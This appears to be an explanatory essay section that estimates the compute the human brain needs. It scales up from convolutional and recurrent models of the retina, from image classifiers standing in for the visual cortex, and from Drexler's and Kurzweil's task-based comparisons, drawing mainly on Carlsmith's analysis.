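In 2019 Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a convolutional network to predict how output cells in the salamander retina fire in response to natural scenes. According to Carlsmith, the correlation between its predictions and the recordings was above 0.7, while the retina's own reliability was 0.8. The network comes much closer to matching the retina's output than Moravec's comparison does, and it needs far more compute.

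Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* gives the size of each layer of the network. The input is a patch of 50 by 50 pixels at 40 moments, 10 milliseconds apart, so it covers the last 0.4 seconds. Each unit in the first layer combines a square of 15 by 15 pixels at all 40 moments. Each unit in the second layer combines a smaller square of the first layer's results, and the last layer combines all of the second layer's results to predict one cell's firing rate.

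| Layer | Units | FLOP per unit | FLOP every 10 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,368 | 18,001 | 187 million |
| Second | 5,408 | 1,937 | 10.5 million |
| Last | 1 for each output cell | 10,816 | 10,816 for each output cell |

A network for one output cell uses 197 million FLOP every 10 milliseconds, or about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Giving each of the retina's million output cells its own network would take 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

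But a second cell that responds to the same patch can reuse the first two layers' results, so it adds only 10,816 FLOP to each step. If 2,500 cells share the network, the total rises to 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or about 9 million FLOP/s per cell. A million cells would make 400 groups of this size, so the whole retina would need about 10¹³ FLOP/s.

Sharing therefore reduces the estimate by a factor of about 2,000. The predictions could be identical, because the only change is that the machine computes common intermediate results once instead of 2,500 times. The fast Fourier transform saves work in a similar way. An estimate that multiplies the computation for one cell modelled alone by the number of cells can greatly overstate the computation needed for a region's input-output function.

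The same mistake may affect the estimate of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s from the simulated pyramidal cell, which assumes a separate network for every neuron in the brain. Cortical neurons may be able to share less computation, because each receives its own mixture of inputs. Still, a network trained to reproduce a whole circuit could need much less compute than one network per neuron.

Nobody has tested the retinal network with 2,500 cells, but Baccus could easily imagine scaling up to that number. A typical experiment involves 5 to 15 cells, and with ten cells sharing a network, modeling the retina would take about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The network might need more kinds of feature to predict all 20 or so types of output cell in the human retina. Doubling the number of features in both layers would roughly double the computation, which is a small increase compared with the reduction from sharing. *Context-dependent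 selectivity to natural images in the retina* also describes a retinal network in which several cells share a layer of features, while each cell has its own weights for the features and their locations.

### Where the factor of 10,000 comes from

Even with sharing, the network needs about 10,000 times as much compute as Moravec's program. Moravec allows 100 calculations per fibre, ten times a second, while the network does about 90,000 per cell, a hundred times a second. The network therefore updates 10 times as often and does about 900 times as many calculations per cell in each update as Moravec allows per fibre.

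The network updates more often because its specification requires it to predict how firing changes from one 10-millisecond interval to the next, while Moravec's machine has to report edges and movement only as often as people can distinguish images.

Part of the remaining factor of 900 arises because the network recombines 40 moments at every step. If its first layer needed only the latest moment, the work per cell would fall from 90,000 FLOP to about 17,000, a factor of five. The other factor of about 170 comes from the network having more features and larger filters than Moravec's edge detectors.

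Some of that extra computation probably performs functions Moravec left out. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* describes how researchers analyzed a convolutional model of the retina and explained its responses to reversed motion and missing flashes. But some of the computation may be unnecessary. Baccus thinks a fairly small network would probably be enough, and that adding a few of the retina's nonlinear mechanisms could make his own network simpler. Carlsmith is surprised that the functions missing from Moravec's list would require 10,000 to 100,000 times as much compute as detecting edges and motion. An image classifier that processes ten pictures a second, each much larger than the retinal network's input, needs only about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

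In 2017 Batty and colleagues predicted the firing of primate retinal cells with a recurrent network, which processes only the current image and carries forward a summary of earlier ones. It captured about 80 percent of the variation that a model could explain. Carlsmith estimates that it uses about 10⁵ FLOP for each step of 0.83 milliseconds, or roughly 10⁸ FLOP/s. For a single cell, that is more than a hundred times less than the convolutional network uses. But Carlsmith wasn't sure how many cells could share the recurrent network, so he allowed one for each cell, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina. That is ten times as much as the shared convolutional network uses, so which network seems to take less computation depends on how many cells are assumed to share it.

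Counting the retina's synapses gives a lower figure than either network. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated that the retina needs at least 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. He assumed a billion synapses, each requiring one multiplication about 12 times a second. Carlsmith notes that Sarpeshkar gave little justification for these assumptions.

A more generous version of the same calculation starts from Meister's view, reported in Open Philanthropy's notes, that very compact neuron models with simple synapses predict the retina's output well. A functional model would need at most one of these for each cell, and probably fewer, because a program could model whole populations together. Running an Izhikevich model for each of the retina's roughly 10⁸ cells, at 10⁴ FLOP/s each, would take about 10¹² FLOP/s. Updating a billion synapses every millisecond would add about as much again. The total is still only about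 a fifth of what the shared network needs.

Modelling every cell in the retina could take less compute than using a general-purpose convolutional network trained to match only the retina's output, because the network doesn't follow the retina's procedure. Each unit in the network's first layer combines 9,000 numbers at every step, whereas a retinal cell has about ten synapses on average and can carry some effects of the past in its own voltage.

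A model can also have a high average correlation and still fail in an important way. Baccus gives the example of a model that misses a tiger in the bushes, an error that might barely change its score. To match the retina's output, a model would have to reproduce such rare signals, along with the effects of changes in lighting and the correlations between cells, which his laboratory had not fully tested.

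### Scaling up from the retina

To get from the retina to the whole brain, someone has to decide how much larger the brain is, and the answer depends on what they measure. Carlsmith applies several measures to the three estimates for the retina:

| Measure | Brain compared with retina | From edges and motion | From the shared network | From the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
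| Energy | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |

The figures in the third column are calculations per second, and those in the last two are FLOP/s. The range based on mass is wide partly because published weights for the retina differ so much. Moravec used 0.02 grams, while the dimensions Sarpeshkar gives imply 0.4 grams.

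Moravec's best-known figure for the brain, 10¹⁴ calculations per second, comes from scaling up his figure for the retina by volume. *Robot Predictions Evolution* recounts that in the 1980s he scaled by the number of neurons instead and got 10¹³. His retina figure works out to about 10 calculations per second for each of its 10⁸ cells, while his best-known brain figure works out to 1,000 per neuron. Scaling by volume therefore assumes that a typical neuron elsewhere needs 100 times as much compute as one in the retina.

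Moravec defended comparing the retina with the brain by volume because retinal neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg objected that the tissues differ too much for this, and preferred to count neurons. Synapse counts support Moravec, since the average neuron in the brain has at least a hundred times as many synapses as the average retinal cell. If each synapse adds to the computation, an estimate based on neuron counts will be too low.

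The values in the table range from 10¹² to 10²⁰, or eight powers of ten. Five of those come from choosing whether the retinal model has to perform a task or reproduce a set of spike trains, compared with three from choosing whether to measure size in neurons or synapses.

Every row also relies on the assumption that the chosen unit, such as a gram or a synapse, needs as much compute elsewhere in the brain as it does in the retina. Meister is sympathetic to scaling up this way to get an upper limit, because the retina isn't especially simple. It probably has about a hundred cell types and uses almost every known neurotransmitter. Moravec even suggested that evolution had packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue, because vision is so important.

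Baccus is less sure. When Carlsmith asked him whether neurons in the cortex would need about as much compute as those in the retina, he said "maybe". He worries most about feedback, which is common in the cortex and could make spike timing important to within a millisecond. A model with 10-millisecond steps would then need ten times as many. Carlsmith is particularly concerned that the retina learns much less than the rest of the brain. He treats the estimates from retinal networks as only weak evidence that the brain needs more than his mechanistic range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That seems right, because the compute those networks use depends heavily on design choices that nobody has shown to be necessary.

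### The visual cortex as a classifier

Dividing the compute used by the EfficientNet-B2 classifier by the visual cortex's share of the brain's neurons gave a whole-brain estimate of 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s. This calculation assumes that the classifier does all of the visual cortex's work. Carlsmith replaces that assumption with two guesses about how much of the visual cortex's capacity goes to tasks like classification and how much larger the classifier would have to be to do them as well as people do.

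| Share of the visual cortex's capacity | Share of the brain's capacity | Increase in the classifier's compute | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| 1% of the primary visual cortex (V1) | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The tenfold increase allows for the difference in input size, since the optic nerve has about a million fibres and the classifier takes in about 150,000 numbers. The hundredfold increase is roughly what it takes to run BiT-L, a larger classifier that performs better on unfamiliar photographs. Carlsmith admits that he chose the thousandfold increase arbitrarily.

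The share of a region's work that a classifier does is just as uncertain. One possible guide is how much of the region's activity the classifier can predict. In recordings from monkeys, what the animal saw explained about 28 percent of the variation in the activity of half of the V1 neurons, and networks trained to recognise objects could predict about half of that, or 7 percent of the variation over all the neurons. But predicting 7 percent of the variation doesn't mean doing 7 percent of the work. Carlsmith doubts that it always makes sense to ask what share of a region's work a machine does, and compares this to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

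Using a larger model also raises the estimate of the brain's compute. *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* repeats the calculation with CoAtNet-7, which uses 2.6 × 10¹² FLOP per picture. At ten pictures a second, and with V1 holding about 0.3 percent of the brain's neurons, this gives 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

More recent models give similar figures. DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025, has about 7 billion weights in its largest version and can label photographs with a small classifier added on top. It divides a picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and applies nearly all its weights to each square. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 256 squares, so with one multiplication and one addition for each weight, it takes roughly

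256 × 7 × 10⁹ × 2 = 3.6 × 10¹² FLOP

Processing ten pictures a second at 3.6 × 10¹² FLOP each takes 3.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Dividing by 1 to 10 percent, as in the original calculation, gives 3.6 × 10¹⁴ to 3.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, which is 3,600 times the estimate from EfficientNet-B2.

If the job is to sort ordinary photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do, EfficientNet-B2 still shows that 10¹⁰ FLOP/s is enough, so the visual cortex did not become 3,600 times harder to replace between 2020 and 2025. A later model could only lower that figure. A larger model is a reason to raise the estimate only if the job includes something the smaller one can't do. For example, the estimate rises if the job includes finding and locating several objects in a picture instead of giving the whole picture one label. EfficientDet-D7 does this with about 300 times as much compute as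 EfficientNet-B2, and at ten pictures a second it would give an estimate of 3 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the brain.

### The visual cortex as a set of outputs

A classifier outputs 1,000 numbers for each picture, while the visual cortex sends spikes along a vast number of fibres. The compute needed to reproduce those spikes can be roughly estimated from the retinal network. Suppose that one in ten neurons in the visual cortex sends signals to the rest of the brain, and that each of these takes 10⁷ FLOP/s to predict, like an output cell in the shared retinal network. Carlsmith estimates that the visual cortex has 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ neurons, so it would have 10⁸ to 10⁹ outputs, which would take 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to predict. Scaling up by the number of neurons gives 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain, at least 100,000 times the original estimate from the classifier.

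The result is the same at both ends of the range because a larger visual cortex has more outputs but is also a larger share of the brain. The classifier's compute is 10¹⁰ FLOP/s whatever the size of the region it replaces, so a larger visual cortex implies that the whole brain needs less compute. The neuron count, one of the main uncertainties in the original estimate, therefore cancels out when the job is to reproduce the outputs.

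The main uncertainty is now the compute for each output. If many more cells could share the same features, each might need only the last layer of the network, or about 10⁶ FLOP/s, which would lower the estimate for the brain to 10¹⁶. If feedback required 1-millisecond steps, the original figure would rise to 10¹⁸. The share of neurons with outside connections is also an assumption, and the estimate would change in proportion to it.

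Even that much compute might not produce a close match. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* describes a network with two convolutional layers that predicted firing rates in macaque V1 better than various other models. But in the monkey recordings that Carlsmith cites, a three-layer network trained on the neurons' responses explained only 49.8 percent of the variation that a model could explain. Features from a network trained to classify images predicted the same neurons' responses slightly better, explaining 51.6 percent.

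That small difference suggests that a classifier already computes many of the features needed to predict V1. Much of the extra compute needed to match the output may therefore go into predicting each neuron separately and updating the predictions more often. But these experiments used still images, and the visual cortex also responds to movement, learns, and fills in missing parts of a scene, so matching all of its output would probably require more features.

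### A comparison without a brain region

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler compared machines with the brain without modelling any particular region. One of his examples was Baidu's Deep Speech 2, which transcribes English and Mandarin about as accurately as people do and needs about 10⁹ FLOP/s to keep up with one speaker. Drexler assumed that the equivalent task in people takes more than a thousandth of the brain's capacity, which would put the whole brain below 10¹² FLOP/s. Google's translation system needs 10¹¹ FLOP/s to translate one sentence a second. For that task he assumed 1 percent of the brain's capacity, which gives 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

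Drexler compared machines' performance with a whole person's, so he did not have to draw a boundary around a brain region. But he still needed to know what share of the brain's activity the task takes. It is hard to see what experiment would show whether speech takes 0.1 percent or 1 percent, a difference that would change his estimate by a factor of ten.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil based an early estimate of the brain's compute on a simulation of regions of the human auditory system by Lloyd Watts and his colleagues. He put the compute needed to locate sounds at 10¹¹ calculations per second. That is 100 times what Deep Speech 2 uses to transcribe speech, though locating a voice seems easier than transcribing it. Kurzweil assumed that these regions make up a thousandth of the brain, which gives 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain.

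Comparisons like Drexler's also depend on the brain being reasonably good at the chosen task. Suppose someone takes a minute to multiply two large numbers, using 1 percent of their brain. A computer can do this in one FLOP, so the same reasoning would put the whole brain at about 2 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks recognising objects is a better test, because animals have always needed to spot food and predators, whereas the brain didn't evolve to multiply large numbers. Understanding speech is probably a fair test too, but translating written sentences is a more recent skill, and the brain may devote far more capacity to it than the task requires.
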